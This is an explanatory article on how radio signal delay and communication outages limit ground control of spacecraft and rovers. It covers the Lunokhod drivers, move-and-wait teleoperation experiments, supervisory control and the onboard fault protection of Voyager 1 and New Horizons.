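# Signal Delay Beyond Earth Orbit, Onboard Autonomy and Human Control

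## Signal delay and what it does to remote control

Signal delay is the time a radio signal spends travelling between a machine and the people who control it. Near Earth it is a fraction of a second, and operators can mostly ignore it. It grows to more than a second at the Moon, minutes at Mars and hours at the outer planets. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so a better transmitter cannot shorten the delay.

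Space agencies have adapted to signal delay by giving up some moment-to-moment control. Engineers either build a spacecraft to make certain decisions on board, or make the decisions themselves in advance and send them as instructions. Both approaches raise questions of authority as well as engineering, namely what a machine may do while nobody can reach it and who sets the limits. "The ground" means the people and computers on Earth that operate a spacecraft, and much of the subject concerns which decisions the ground can still make in time.

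### How long a signal takes

The one-way light time t is the distance d divided by the speed of light c, which is about 299,792 kilometers per second:

t = d / c

Twice that is the round-trip time, the least possible delay between an event far away and the arrival of Earth's response to it.

| Place | Distance from Earth | One-way light time | Round-trip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geosynchronous orbit | 35,790 km | 0.12 s | 0.24 s |
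| Moon (average) | 384,400 km | 1.28 s | 2.56 s |
| Mars | 55 to 401 million km | 3 to 22 min | 6 to 45 min |
| Jupiter | 588 to 968 million km | 33 to 54 min | 65 to 108 min |
| Neptune (average) | 4.5 billion km | 4 h 10 min | 8 h 20 min |
| Voyager 1 (November 2026) | 25.9 billion km | 24 h | 48 h |

NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* gives the light times for the Moon, Mars and Neptune. The altitude of geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with Earth's rotation, comes from NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG). The Jupiter row follows from the sizes of Earth's and Jupiter's orbits.

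Some published figures for the signal delay to Mars are wrong. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* gives a one-way time of roughly four to 24 minutes, but a 24-minute delay would require Mars to be 432 million kilometers away. Earth gets no farther than about 152 million kilometers from the Sun and Mars no farther than about 249 million, so even on opposite sides of the Sun they are at most about 401 million kilometers apart, a distance light travels in 22.3 minutes. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, a 2026 preprint by de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, gives a figure that is too low. It lists a "worst-case" Mars round trip of 840 seconds, or 14 minutes, although its own radio calculations place Mars at up to 2.67 times the Earth–Sun distance, which makes the round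 trip 44 minutes.

Voyager 1, the last row of the table, is a NASA probe launched in 1977. It reached a distance of one light-day at 2:16 a.m. Pacific time on November 18, 2026, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Makes History Reaching One Light-Day from Earth*. Its team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California had to wait until the next morning to hear from it at that point. Signals from any distant spacecraft are delayed, so operators subtract the light time from a signal's arrival time to work out when something happened, and add it to a command's sending time to work out when the command will arrive. The spacecraft may have moved, burned fuel or changed its configuration in the meantime, so a command that was right when sent can be wrong when it arrives.

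### Delay and lost contact

Outages, during which no signal arrives, have different causes and remedies from signal delay. NASA's Artemis II mission, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in an Orion capsule in April 2026, had two planned outages within five days, neither related to signal delay.

On April 6 Orion passed behind the Moon, which blocked its radio path to Earth. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6* reports that contact was lost at 6:44 p.m. Eastern time and returned at about 7:24, close to the 41 minutes forecast in NASA JPL's *Networks Keeping NASA’s Artemis II Mission Connected*. During the outage the capsule made its closest approach to the Moon and, two minutes later, reached its greatest distance from Earth, 252,756 miles. With a clear path, a signal would have covered that distance in 1.36 seconds, so the outage lasted nearly 900 times as long as a round trip.

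Four days after the Moon blocked Orion's radio signal, the capsule lost contact again during reentry. It met the upper atmosphere at 7:53 p.m. on April 10, at 35 times the speed of sound, and the air around it heated into plasma, an electrically charged gas that cut off the radio. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 10* (2026) records that controllers expected a blackout of about six minutes and had contact again by 8:00. In The Space Review's *Opening the path to the lunar surface*, Rick Henfling, the flight director for the entry, said of the wait without data, "we’re trying to figure out what to do with ourselves." The blackout began and ended when his team had calculated, which he took as a sign that the capsule was flying itself correctly. The timing was weak evidence of what had happened during the blackout, but controllers had nothing else until the data came down. Orion also lost contact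 briefly about 51 minutes after launch, while still close to Earth, as NASA's administrator confirmed in remarks carried by Starlust's *Artemis II*.

Roughly every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, an alignment called solar conjunction, and the Sun's radio noise interferes with the link. In April 2013 NASA kept its Curiosity rover parked for some weeks around conjunction, though it still recorded the weather and radiation. De Curtò and colleagues calculated the signal strength of a typical Mars link. At 2.25 times the Earth–Sun distance, the signal exceeds the required strength by 3.5 decibels (a logarithmic measure of power). At conjunction, at 2.67 times that distance, it falls short by 1.5 decibels. The extra distance accounts for only about 1.5 of the 5 decibels lost. By their calculation, cutting the data rate from 64 to 4 kilobits per second would restore the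 link with 10.5 decibels to spare. Conjunction comes close to the time when Mars is farthest away, so the longest delay and the worst outage tend to coincide, and it is easy to mistake one for the cause of the other.

The most ordinary outage is a wait for an antenna, during which a mission cannot send commands to its spacecraft. NASA talks to spacecraft at and beyond the Moon through the Deep Space Network, a set of large antennas in California, Spain and Australia. The three sites are spaced so that one always faces any given spacecraft as the Earth turns, as the network's Artemis II manager, Kathleen Harmon, explains in NASA's *I Am Artemis*. But the network has too few antennas. NASA OIG's *Revitalizing the Deep Space Network to Support NASA’s Growing Space Exploration Program* counts 14 for more than 40 missions, and NASA OIG's 2023 audit found that demand exceeded supply by as much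 as 40 percent at times. Crewed flights get priority. The other missions have no ranking, and their managers negotiate the schedule months ahead. Over five years, NASA's missions received between 8,500 and 15,000 fewer hours of antenna time than they had requested.

Artemis I, the uncrewed test flight of 2022, used more than 900 hours of antenna time on NASA's Deep Space Network in 25 days. This reduced or delayed data from the James Webb Space Telescope and the Mars rovers. According to Ars Technica's *After nearly breaking, NASA's Deep Space Network "worked well" on Artemis II* (2026), the network handled Artemis II better in April 2026, partly because the flight was much shorter and carried fewer small satellites that also needed tracking. Howell (2026) reported in *NASA expands Deep Space Network with giant new dish in California desert* that NASA has since added another dish in California.

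Money and planning can shorten all of these outages except perhaps the one caused by plasma. NASA has hired Intuitive Machines to develop relay satellites around the Moon, which would pass signals to and from the far side. NASA JPL wrote that blackouts "remain an aspect of all missions" working on the far side, and jatan.space, a site about lunar exploration, questioned the word "all". The objection is fair, since China has kept relay satellites near the Moon for its far-side landers since 2018. A relay can prevent forty minutes of silence, but it slightly increases the signal delay because the path through the relay is longer than a straight line to the lander.

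### When the ground can decide

Every event that calls for a response has a decision deadline: the time between its first sign and the moment after which no action can change the outcome. The ground can make the decision only if

decision deadline > round-trip time + wait for contact + time people need to decide

The round-trip time depends only on distance. The wait includes all the delays described in the last few paragraphs, as well as those from jamming, in which an opponent deliberately drowns out the signal. The time people need includes reading the data, agreeing on a diagnosis, and writing and checking the commands.

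Suppose a valve sticks open on a spacecraft near the Moon, and the spacecraft will lose the propellant it needs within ten minutes. A signal takes 2.6 seconds to make the round trip, which leaves the ground nine minutes and 57 seconds to respond. That may be enough for a team that has rehearsed the failure. But if the valve sticks just as the spacecraft passes behind the Moon, contact is lost for 40 minutes and the ground learns of the fault half an hour too late, even though the light time is the same.

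At Mars, whether controllers on Earth can save the propellant depends on the date. When the planet is as near as it ever gets, the round trip takes six minutes, which leaves controllers just under four minutes to understand the fault and send a command, provided that an antenna is already listening. When Mars is farthest away, the first sign of trouble reaches Earth 22 minutes after the valve sticks, twelve minutes after the propellant has run out. At 90 million kilometers, the round trip alone takes the full ten minutes before the propellant is gone. Mars does not always come that close. At its closest approach in February 2027 it is about 101 million kilometers away, so controllers could not save the propellant on any day of that season.

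JPL listens to Voyager 1 daily but normally sends it commands only once a week. A routine command may therefore wait on Earth for longer than the 48 hours a signal takes to reach the probe and return.

De Curtò and colleagues propose an Autonomy Necessity Score to measure how much autonomy a mission needs. It is the base-10 logarithm of one plus the round-trip time in seconds, divided by five and capped at one. A satellite in low Earth orbit scores 0.06, a Mars landing 0.585 and a buoy on Saturn's moon Titan 0.796. The Mars figure would be about 0.685 with the correct greatest distance. A larger problem is that they introduce the score as a ratio of delay to the timescale of critical events, but the equation includes only the delay. Voyager 1 would get the maximum score of one, although a probe coasting through interstellar space can often wait days for an answer. A Moon lander a few seconds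 from the surface would score near the bottom of the scale. The paper also plots delay against the timescale of events, which is the useful comparison.

### Steering on old information

The deadline test treats control as a single decision, but steering is a long series of decisions, each correcting the result of the last. During steering, delay can also turn sensible corrections into ones that drive the machine off course.

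Take a rover that should follow a straight line, and let x be its sideways distance from that line. An operator on Earth steers it back at a speed proportional to the error on the screen. By the time the correction takes effect, the error on the screen is one round trip old. If T is the round-trip time, then

dx/dt = −k · x(t − T)

The gain, k, measures how hard the operator corrects for a given error. The correction time, 1/k, is how long it would take to remove the error if the rover kept moving back at its initial speed. Without delay, any positive gain brings the rover back to the line, and a higher gain does so faster. With delay, the rover keeps receiving "move left" for a full round trip after it crosses the line. It overshoots, the operator corrects the overshoot just as late, and if the gain is high enough, each swing is wider than the one before.

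That begins at the point where a swing neither grows nor dies away, x = cos(ωt). Substituting this into the equation gives ω sin(ωt) = k cos(ωt − ωT). The two sides are equal at all times if ωT = π/2 and ω = k, so kT = π/2. The swings shrink below that value and grow above it, which gives the textbook result in control engineering that the loop is stable only if gain times delay is less than π/2.

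The correction time 1/k must therefore be longer than 2T/π. That is about 1.6 seconds for the Moon, where T is 2.56 seconds, and about 28 minutes for Mars at its farthest, where T is 44.6 minutes. At these limits of stability, the rover would weave from side to side almost indefinitely. To return to the line without any overshoot, the correction time has to be at least 2.72 times T (the factor is the constant e), or about seven seconds at the Moon and two hours at Mars. Anything faster than that, such as a wheel sliding off a rock, is over before continuous steering from Earth can deal with it.

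Human reaction time adds to T, and half a second of it raises the limit at the Moon to about two seconds. But the limit applies only to an operator who corrects continuously and treats the old picture as current. An operator can instead move the rover a short way, stop, and wait for a fresh image, which is stable at any distance but very slow. Or a computer on Earth can predict where the rover will be when the command arrives, and the operator can steer the predicted rover. This works only as well as the prediction, which is very accurate for a probe coasting in orbit and much less accurate for wheels on sand. According to *Autonomy for Space Robots*, a review by three JPL engineers (Nesnas, Fesq and Volpe, 2021), the main lesson of two decades on the surface of Mars is that controllers on Earth are much less able to predict the outcome of their own plans once a machine touches a planet.

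### Handing decisions over

In teleoperation, a person steers a machine directly, either continuously or step by step, and does all the perceiving and deciding. The stability limit affects this form of control most, so operators use it at the Moon but not at Mars.

A command sequence is a list of timed instructions that operators send in advance and the spacecraft executes by its own clock. People still choose every action, but they are not involved when the spacecraft carries it out. Most deep-space flight works this way. Nesnas and colleagues give the examples of Galileo and Cassini, NASA's orbiters at Jupiter and Saturn, which could run unattended for up to 14 days between antenna sessions. Operators can plan that far ahead because gravity makes an orbiter's path predictable enough to calculate where it will be in two weeks.

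Under supervisory control, people set a goal and limits, the machine works out the steps, and people review the result. Rover drivers sometimes mark safe and unsafe zones on images taken from orbit, and the rover finds its own way inside the safe corridor. With onboard autonomy, the spacecraft chooses actions without waiting for the ground. NASA defines autonomy as "the ability of a system to achieve goals while operating independently ...", and such a system can include astronauts. Orion was independent of Houston while it was behind the Moon, but the four people aboard were not under a machine's command.

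These forms overlap. A sequence may contain a condition, such as "if the temperature passes this value, switch off the heater". Even a spacecraft that otherwise follows a script carries software that can put it into safe mode, a minimal state in which it protects its power, temperature and radio link and waits for instructions from the ground.

Nesnas and colleagues hold that autonomy is required only when three conditions are met together: something changes in the spacecraft or its surroundings, nobody could have predicted the change, and the response has to come before the next chance to communicate. Failing the deadline test therefore does not always mean that a machine has to decide. If people can foresee the change, they can put the response into a command sequence, even if the event will be over in seconds.

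Skeptics of onboard autonomy, according to the review, argue that deep-space missions are rare and expensive, that the situations they meet are too varied for software to reason about, and that delays within the solar system are hours at most, so it makes sense for a spacecraft to stop and ask Earth. The review calls this reasonable and concedes that it describes current practice, in which missions adopt autonomy only when they cannot succeed without it. Operators often go further and disable or restrict a spacecraft's automatic fault responses during critical events, for fear of an unexpected reaction at the worst moment. The review counters that asking Earth works only while outcomes stay predictable and the spacecraft has the time, power and bandwidth to wait. A lander on Jupiter's moon Europa might lack both the predictability and the resources, because it would be short of power and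 warmth and sampling a surface nobody has seen up close.

Intrepid, a proposed lunar rover, would drive 1,800 kilometers in four years and place instruments hundreds of times. Signal delay at the Moon is trivial, but a study of the mission concluded that the rover would still have to run largely by itself because it could not get enough communication time. Some of the need for autonomy therefore comes from busy antennas and ambitious schedules rather than distance, and more infrastructure could reduce that part.

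It is unclear how good onboard judgment could become. De Curtò and colleagues gave three language models ten invented spacecraft emergencies, and the best model chose correctly 80 percent of the time, though ten scenarios are a small test. All the answers came back within two seconds, which they consider compatible with a radiation-hardened computer in space. But they ran the models through a commercial cloud service, so the result is weak evidence of how fast the models would run on flight hardware.

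A person is *in the loop* if the machine needs approval for each action, and *on the loop* if the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. Being on the loop removes the wait for approval, but delay still limits the person's ability to stop the machine. The person sees an action begin one light time late, and the order to stop takes another light time to arrive. At the Moon, a person can halt anything that lasts more than a few seconds. When Mars is at its farthest, the earliest possible order to stop arrives almost 45 minutes after the action begins, so any shorter action is already finished. People can stop these shorter actions only if the machine announces what it intends and then waits for at least a round trip plus the time they need to object, which brings back the delay that being on the loop had removed.

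The remaining option is advance authorization, a permission given before contact is lost that states what the machine may do, within what limits and for how long. Eurasia Review argues that such permissions should specify the region the machine may enter, the kinds of action allowed, the reserves it must not touch, and the decisions that need fresh approval. The permission must also cover what happens when it expires. A rover can stop and wait for Earth, but a capsule halfway through the atmosphere cannot pause, so its instructions must tell it how to keep flying.

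## Driving machines on the Moon from Earth and from orbit

The Moon is close enough for people on Earth to steer a machine there step by step. The Soviet Union did this first, with two eight-wheeled rovers. Lunokhod 1 landed in November 1970 and worked for ten months, and Lunokhod 2 worked for four months in 1973. Military officers drove both from a control center near Simferopol in Crimea.

### The Lunokhod crews

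Each crew had five people. The driver used a lever with fixed positions, such as forward, stop, or a turn of 5 or 20 degrees. A navigator worked out the rover's position, a flight engineer watched its systems, and an antenna operator kept the rover's narrow radio beam pointed at Earth as it tilted and turned. The commander heard their reports, chose the route and had his own stop button. Vyacheslav Dovgan (2019) recalled his time as one of the drivers in *We Don’t Need Reckless On the Moon*. Two crews relieved each other every two hours because of the strain, and a working day lasted nine or ten hours. The crews had trained on a hectare of imitation lunar ground, using a full-size model with the signal delay built into its controls.

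Lunokhod 1's radio link was too slow for ordinary television, so the rover sent still pictures. The crew could set the interval between them to 3.2, 5.76, 10.88 or 21.12 seconds. SpaceNews reported that the team had "visual delays of up to 20 seconds", which is close to the slowest setting. Most of that delay came from waiting for the next picture rather than from the distance to the Moon.

Suppose a rock came into view just after the camera took a picture. The next picture followed 3.2 to 21.12 seconds later and took 1.3 seconds to reach Earth. A stop command then took another 1.3 seconds to reach the rover. Even a driver who reacted instantly would have needed between 5.8 and 23.7 seconds to stop the rover. Signal travel time made up 45 percent of that total at the fastest picture setting and 11 percent at the slowest.

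Dovgan writes that the rover could travel 2.3 to 8.3 meters during such a wait, even at the lower of its two speeds. Drivers could judge the ground well only up to eight or nine meters ahead, because the details merged beyond that. During the longest wait, the rover could cross nearly all the ground its driver had examined before a new picture arrived. The drivers stuck a transparent film on the screen, with lines to show where the wheels would go and marks at two, four, six and eight meters.

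The rover had one automatic safety function. According to EBSCO's *Soviet Rover Lunokhod 1 Lands on the Moon*, its brakes engaged on slopes steeper than 45 degrees and held until the crew could steer it away.

Lunokhod 1 covered 10.5 kilometers. Lunokhod 2 covered about 39, according to LROC's *Trundling Across the Moon*, which reports measurements of the rover's tracks in images from a NASA lunar orbiter. The original figure was 37 kilometers, and Dovgan gives 42. The Apollo 17 astronauts drove 35.9 kilometers in three days in December 1972. The American Astronomical Society's *This Month in Astronomical History* (2022) attributes the long Apollo drives to having a driver on board, who could steer without delay, and to a vehicle that could reach 18 kilometers per hour, compared with two for Lunokhod 1. The comparison cannot show how much difference the delay made, because the faster vehicle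 would have helped even with a delay and the astronauts could see the ground directly.

Lunokhod 2 gives better evidence, because it drove over some of the same ground more than once. Alexander Basilevsky, who led the geologists, wanted to study some hills, but the managers preferred to cover distance and sent the rover north. He appealed to Moscow and won. By then the rover had gone a long way, so the crew drove it back along its own tracks, then north again along the same route. Basilevsky told the LROC team that these drives were safe and could be fast. The signal delay was the same as before, but the drivers already knew the ground, so much of their usual caution must have come from not knowing what lay ahead.

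### A failed stop command and a crater

On February 11, 1973, Lunokhod 2's crew saw a crater ahead and sent a stop command, but the pictures showed the rover still moving. It stopped only after they had repeated the command three times. Smithsonian magazine's *The Day a Soviet Moon Rover Refused to Stop* takes this account from a since-declassified technical report that the rover's communications team wrote in 1973. Engineers traced the fault to a signal scrambler in the radio system and switched to a spare. Signal delay did not cause the failure but made it harder to recognize. The light on the driver's console that confirmed a command came on 4.1 seconds after he sent it, and until then he could not tell a lost command from one still on its way.

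Three months later the rover drove into a small crater, and soon afterward it stopped working. Dovgan, who was driving, dates the accident to May 9 and says the navigation system had failed. The rover's hinged lid was lined with solar cells. In earlier craters the crew had closed the lid before climbing out, but this time they had orders to leave it open so the electronics would not overheat. The lid scraped the crater wall and picked up dust, which reduced the rover's power.

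Phil Stooke, a planetary cartographer quoted in *Lunokhod found on the Moon -- and on Earth, too* (Lakdawalla, 2010), adds that the rover was driving away from the Sun with poor visibility. With the Sun behind a camera, rocks and craters hide their own shadows, and the ground looks flat. In his account, the accident happened before the lunar night. When the crew closed the lid to keep the rover warm, the soil fell onto the radiators meant to cool it by day, and the rover overheated after it restarted in May. The communications team's report confirms that the inside of the rover reached 47 degrees Celsius on May 10. But it also stresses that the transmitters were well past their warranty, and Smithsonian magazine takes this to mean that the communications system failed.

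None of these accounts lists the signal delay as a cause. A faster signal would not have shown Dovgan a crater that the picture hid, although it might have let him stop sooner once the rover began to tip. For the next rovers, the communications team recommended cameras at least six feet above the ground that could turn independently of the body. The team did not mention the delay, but that proves little, because they could hardly have recommended a shorter one. Still, the evidence points mainly to poor pictures, failing equipment and the order to keep the lid open.

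### Move and wait

Years before Lunokhod 1 landed, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell studied the effect of delay in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their operators picked up a small block with a simple remote hand, which could move in two directions and grip, under delays of about one, two and three seconds. Sheridan and Ferrell reported in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* that under some conditions they could predict how long a task would take with delay from how people performed without it.

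Prediction was possible because people behaved consistently. Ferrell (1965) found in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a short movement, waited to see the result, and then moved again. This avoids the growing swings that occur when a person keeps making corrections based on an old picture, but every wait lasts at least one round trip.

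*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970), a thesis that Sheridan supervised, tested the finding on a more capable arm, which could move and turn in every direction like a human arm. Black created a 3.5-second delay by running videotape from one recorder to another. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from hole to hole and fitted a plate over a peg in 360 trials, half of them with the delay. With the delay, all three adopted move-and-wait without instruction, and the tasks took about ten times as long. The final positioning slowed most, because precise work needed many small moves, each followed by a wait.

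Total time rose in a straight line with the number of waits, as Ferrell had found. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* gives a detailed formula, which reduces to

T = T₀ + N(D + r)

Here T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of waits, D is the round-trip delay and r is the operator's reaction time after each wait. The table compares an operator who has to stop and look ten times with one who has to do so only twice, when T₀ is five seconds and r is half a second.

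| Round-trip delay | Ten waits | Two waits |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, 2.56 s | 36 s | 11 s |
| Black's experiment, 3.5 s | 45 s | 13 s |
| Mars at its nearest, 6 min | 1 h | 12 min |
| Mars at its farthest, 45 min | 7 h 30 min | 1 h 30 min |

With ten waits, a task with a 3.5-second delay would take nine times as long as it would without the delay, close to what Black measured. The Mars figures assume that contact never breaks and that nothing moves during the waits, so a real task would probably take longer.

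Later experiments disagree on how much delay makes people switch to this move-and-wait strategy. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study for remote surgery, found that people began to move and pause beyond 1.5 seconds. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, many participants already did so at 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. The round-trip delay between Earth and the Moon is longer than both. In trials where the first study set the pace, accuracy fell sharply beyond 1.5 seconds, and some participants could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed. The strategy works only for tasks that allow pauses, so an operator could not use it to catch a falling tool.

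ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?*, a report on a talk by the NASA computer scientist Jeremy Frank, states that the signal delay to the Moon makes continuous control from Earth "difficult to impossible". That is reasonable for continuous control, but the Lunokhod crews managed by driving slowly and sending separate commands.

Operators cannot shorten the signal delay without moving closer, but they can stop to look less often if the machine does more between looks. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed that a remote machine should make limited decisions under the supervision of a person at home base. In experiments at MIT, an operator called up short automatic programs on the machine one after another instead of guiding its hand. If a machine can line up a peg with a hole by itself, a person only has to choose the hole and check the result.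 Supervisory control also helps when there is no delay, since a machine can tighten its grip on a slipping object faster than a person can react.

However, the gain depends on the machine doing its part correctly. If it puts the peg in the wrong hole, the person finds out a round trip later and may need several more round trips to undo the mistake. Supervisory control therefore suits tasks that engineers understand well enough to program. A person may still need to look at every step when the ground is unfamiliar or equipment is broken.

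### Moving the driver closer

A person on the Moon or in orbit around it can steer a rover there with almost no delay. From an orbit 100 kilometers up, the longest signal path to a rover on the surface is about 600 kilometers, so the round trip takes at most four thousandths of a second. But the spacecraft circles the Moon in about two hours and has the rover in view for at most 12 minutes of each orbit. Without a relay satellite, its crew would have long waits between contacts. A higher orbit keeps the rover in view longer but slightly increases the delay.

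European engineers have tested control from orbit with astronauts on the International Space Station and robots on Earth. In November 2019, in an experiment called Analog-1, the European Space Agency (ESA) astronaut Luca Parmitano drove a rover around a hangar in the Netherlands and collected rocks with its arm. Geologists in Germany advised him which to take. The station flies only about 400 kilometers up, but signals took about 0.8 seconds to make the round trip. Their detour through relay satellites in geosynchronous orbit accounted for roughly half a second, and ground networks and computers added the rest.

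Parmitano's hand controller let him feel the forces on the rover's gripper. Black's students had no force feedback. They sometimes pressed the remote hand against the table without noticing and wasted several moves before finding out why it was stuck. Black recommended showing the force on a screen instead, because Ferrell had shown that delayed forces on the operator's hand can make the arm unstable. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed control software for Analog-1 that kept the arm stable despite the delay. Parmitano completed the sampling, which shows that the method can work with a 0.8-second delay, but a test with one astronaut cannot show how much better he did than a driver working with the Moon's 2.6-second delay.

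DLR and ESA continued with Surface Avatar, a series of experiments that began in 2022 and was still running in 2025. Astronauts on the station commanded several robots on a simulated Martian landscape near Munich, including a humanoid on wheels and a four-legged walker. An astronaut could steer a robot directly or give it a task to finish by itself, and could switch between the two as the work required. This saves time because controlling robots from orbit shortens the signal delay, and delegating tasks reduces how often the astronaut has to wait.

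Driving from orbit saves more time the farther the machine is from Earth. In the example with ten waits, a driver near the Moon would need about ten seconds, instead of 36 from Earth. Few agencies would send people to lunar orbit for that alone. Near Mars, an orbiting driver would finish the same job in about ten seconds, instead of between one hour and seven and a half hours from Earth.

### Working without the ground's help

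The astronauts near Mars would, however, have delayed access to the people who know their spacecraft best. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018) describes how heavily space station crews depend on mission control. The station sends all its sensor data to Earth, where controllers do nearly all the analysis. The crew make observations and do physical work on board, and they and the controllers deal with leaks and other emergencies together. A crew near Mars could notice a leak immediately but might have to diagnose it alone. The study recommends an onboard system that can assess the whole spacecraft, plan a response and carry it out, as well as designs that allow more time to decide what to do when something fails.

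NASA has tested how crews cope with signal delay by adding one to conversations with the space station. Three astronauts and 18 people in mission control carried out tasks with and without a delay of 50 seconds each way, then rated their own performance and mood. Mavrakis, Law and Shum, in *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, summarize the results as poorer performance, more stress and worse mood. Three astronauts is a very small sample, and self-ratings measure performance only roughly. The delay was also modest. A signal travels about 15 million kilometers in 50 seconds, which is 39 times the distance to the Moon but little more than a quarter of the shortest distance to Mars.

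Mavrakis and colleagues cite simulated missions in which longer delays also increased the workload and stress of controllers on the ground and led to failed tasks. Some crews did not acknowledge commands, so controllers could not tell whether anyone had acted on them. The astronauts in the station study wanted more freedom to act, fewer exchanges with the ground, and text or video messages instead of conversation. One expected a crew travelling to Mars to need less contact with the ground about each step of a procedure.

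A crew near the Moon would lose little of the help they get from controllers, because the delay makes conversation awkward but is short enough for controllers to talk them through a repair. Near Mars, controllers would have to send advice in advance or accept that it might arrive after the crew had acted.

### New rovers and digging machines

Plans for the Moon still include drivers on Earth. In 2024, NASA canceled VIPER, a rover meant to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. In September 2025, it chose the company Blue Origin to deliver the rover, with a landing planned for late 2027. VIPER's drivers will send it a few meters at a time and check the pictures before the next move, much as Ferrell's operators did with their blocks. In 2024, NASA also hired three companies to design a larger vehicle that astronauts could ride during their visits and people on Earth could drive between visits.

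Construction machines repeat the same movements thousands of times, so a short wait at every step would add up. NASA is developing a small robotic excavator meant to dig ten metric tons of lunar soil in a single lunar day. In a 2025 contest that NASA helped run, university teams wrote software that drove a simulated version of the excavator and mapped its surroundings without human help. An excavator keeps returning to the same ground, which should make driving easier, as it did for Lunokhod 2 on its own tracks. Digging is less predictable because every scoop changes the surface and a buried rock can stop the machine. A person on Earth could deal with the occasional rock by move-and-wait, as long as the machine detects that it is stuck and stops.

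## Voyager and New Horizons: how distant spacecraft survive faults alone

An excavator stuck on the Moon can stop and get a reply from Earth within minutes. A spacecraft near Pluto waits at least nine hours for a reply, and Voyager 1 waits two days. In that time, a probe can freeze, run out of power or turn its antenna away from Earth. Engineers therefore give distant spacecraft fault protection, onboard software that detects failures and responds to them using rules written in advance.

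### From a sensor reading to safe mode

Fault protection begins with monitors, small programs that each track one quantity, such as a battery's voltage or a tank's temperature. Sensors produce stray values, so a persistence check usually keeps a monitor from responding until several readings in a row are beyond its threshold.

Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second and one reading in a thousand is false. A monitor that reacted to every bad reading would raise about 86 false alarms a day. If it waits for three in a row, and the errors are independent, it raises about one false alarm in 32 years and reacts only two seconds later to a real failure. But a loose connector or a radiation storm can produce many bad readings together and still set off a false alarm. Waiting for more bad readings would prevent more of these alarms, but engineers have to weigh that against the damage a real failure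 could do in the meantime.

After a monitor detects a fault, the software works through a ranked list of responses, usually starting with the least disruptive. Voyager 1 did this in October 2024, after controllers commanded it to turn on a heater. According to NASA, the probe should have had ample power for the heater, but the command triggered its fault protection. The software first saved power by lowering the main transmitter's data rate. ZME Science's *Voyager 1 forced to turn to vintage transmitter to call home* reports that the software then turned that transmitter off and switched to a much weaker one, last used in 1981.

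*Voyager 1 interstellar spacecraft finds its voice again as NASA restores communications* explains that the software normally turns off nonessential systems first, but controllers had already turned all of them off to save power, so it turned off the main radio transmitter. Rules that had worked when the spacecraft was younger now cut the main link to the people who could correct them. The same article claims that antennas on Earth could not pick up the other, weaker transmitter, but engineers had found its signal by October 22. They left the main transmitter off while they investigated, and it resumed sending data on November 18.

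The most drastic response is usually safe mode, in which the spacecraft stops its science work and waits for instructions from the ground. This doesn't repair the fault, but it gives engineers time to find the cause. Safe mode can still require capable software. Radiation around Jupiter put NASA's Galileo orbiter into safe mode several times. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020) credits Galileo's "smart safing" with keeping the spacecraft at an angle that protected its instruments from heat and cold while operators had no control.

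Fault protection can miss a failure that no monitor measures. In 2022 Voyager 1 returned invalid data about its orientation without triggering any fault response, and people found the problem because the data made no sense. NASA JPL's *Engineers Investigating NASA's Voyager 1 Telemetry Data* notes that the radio signal had not weakened, which suggested that the antenna still pointed at Earth.

### Treating silence as a fault

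A broken receiver is hard to detect on board, because a spacecraft also receives nothing when nobody has sent a command. Engineers deal with this by using a command-loss timer. Each command from Earth restarts the countdown. If it reaches zero, the software treats the receiver as failed and tries to restore contact. It may switch to a spare receiver, try another antenna or turn the spacecraft toward Earth. It keeps each arrangement for a set time, then tries the next, until a command gets through.

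Controllers have a copy of the search schedule, so they can work out which receiver will be on at a given time. They must send a command early enough to arrive while that receiver is on, which for Voyager 1 means a day in advance.

The length of the countdown is a compromise. If controllers send commands once a week, a timer shorter than a week would go off during routine operations. A timer of several months would rarely go off by mistake, but it would leave a spacecraft with a broken receiver out of reach for months. A false alarm can also do harm, because the timer replaces a working receiver with a spare that may have been off for years. To prevent false alarms, controllers have to send a command before the time runs out, even if they want nothing done.

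### New Horizons, ten days from Pluto

In early July 2015, nine and a half years into the flight of NASA's New Horizons probe, controllers at the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland were preparing it for its July 14 flyby of Pluto. They had written a single command sequence for all observations from July 7 to July 16. They loaded it onto the backup computer on July 3 and sent it to the main computer on July 4. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, recorded the briefing at which Glen Fountain, the project manager, explained how the probe then entered safe mode.

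The main computer was writing the new sequence to its permanent memory while compressing earlier observations to free up storage. The two tasks together overloaded the processor. Fault protection switched the spacecraft to the backup computer and put it into safe mode, which stopped all science.

SpaceNews reported that controllers lost the signal from New Horizons at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:15 p.m. Since a signal took about four and a half hours to reach Earth, the spacecraft must have switched to its backup computer at about 9:25 that morning. When controllers noticed the silence, the backup computer's signal had already been travelling for three hours. Fountain's team knew that the backup computer would need about an hour to start transmitting, so they listened for its signal and found it when they expected to. If New Horizons had needed an order to switch computers,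 the team could not have seen the result until almost 11 p.m.

An investigation found no hardware or software fault on the spacecraft. NASA blamed "a hard-to-detect timing flaw in the spacecraft command sequence". Fault protection had therefore responded correctly to a mistake people made on Earth.

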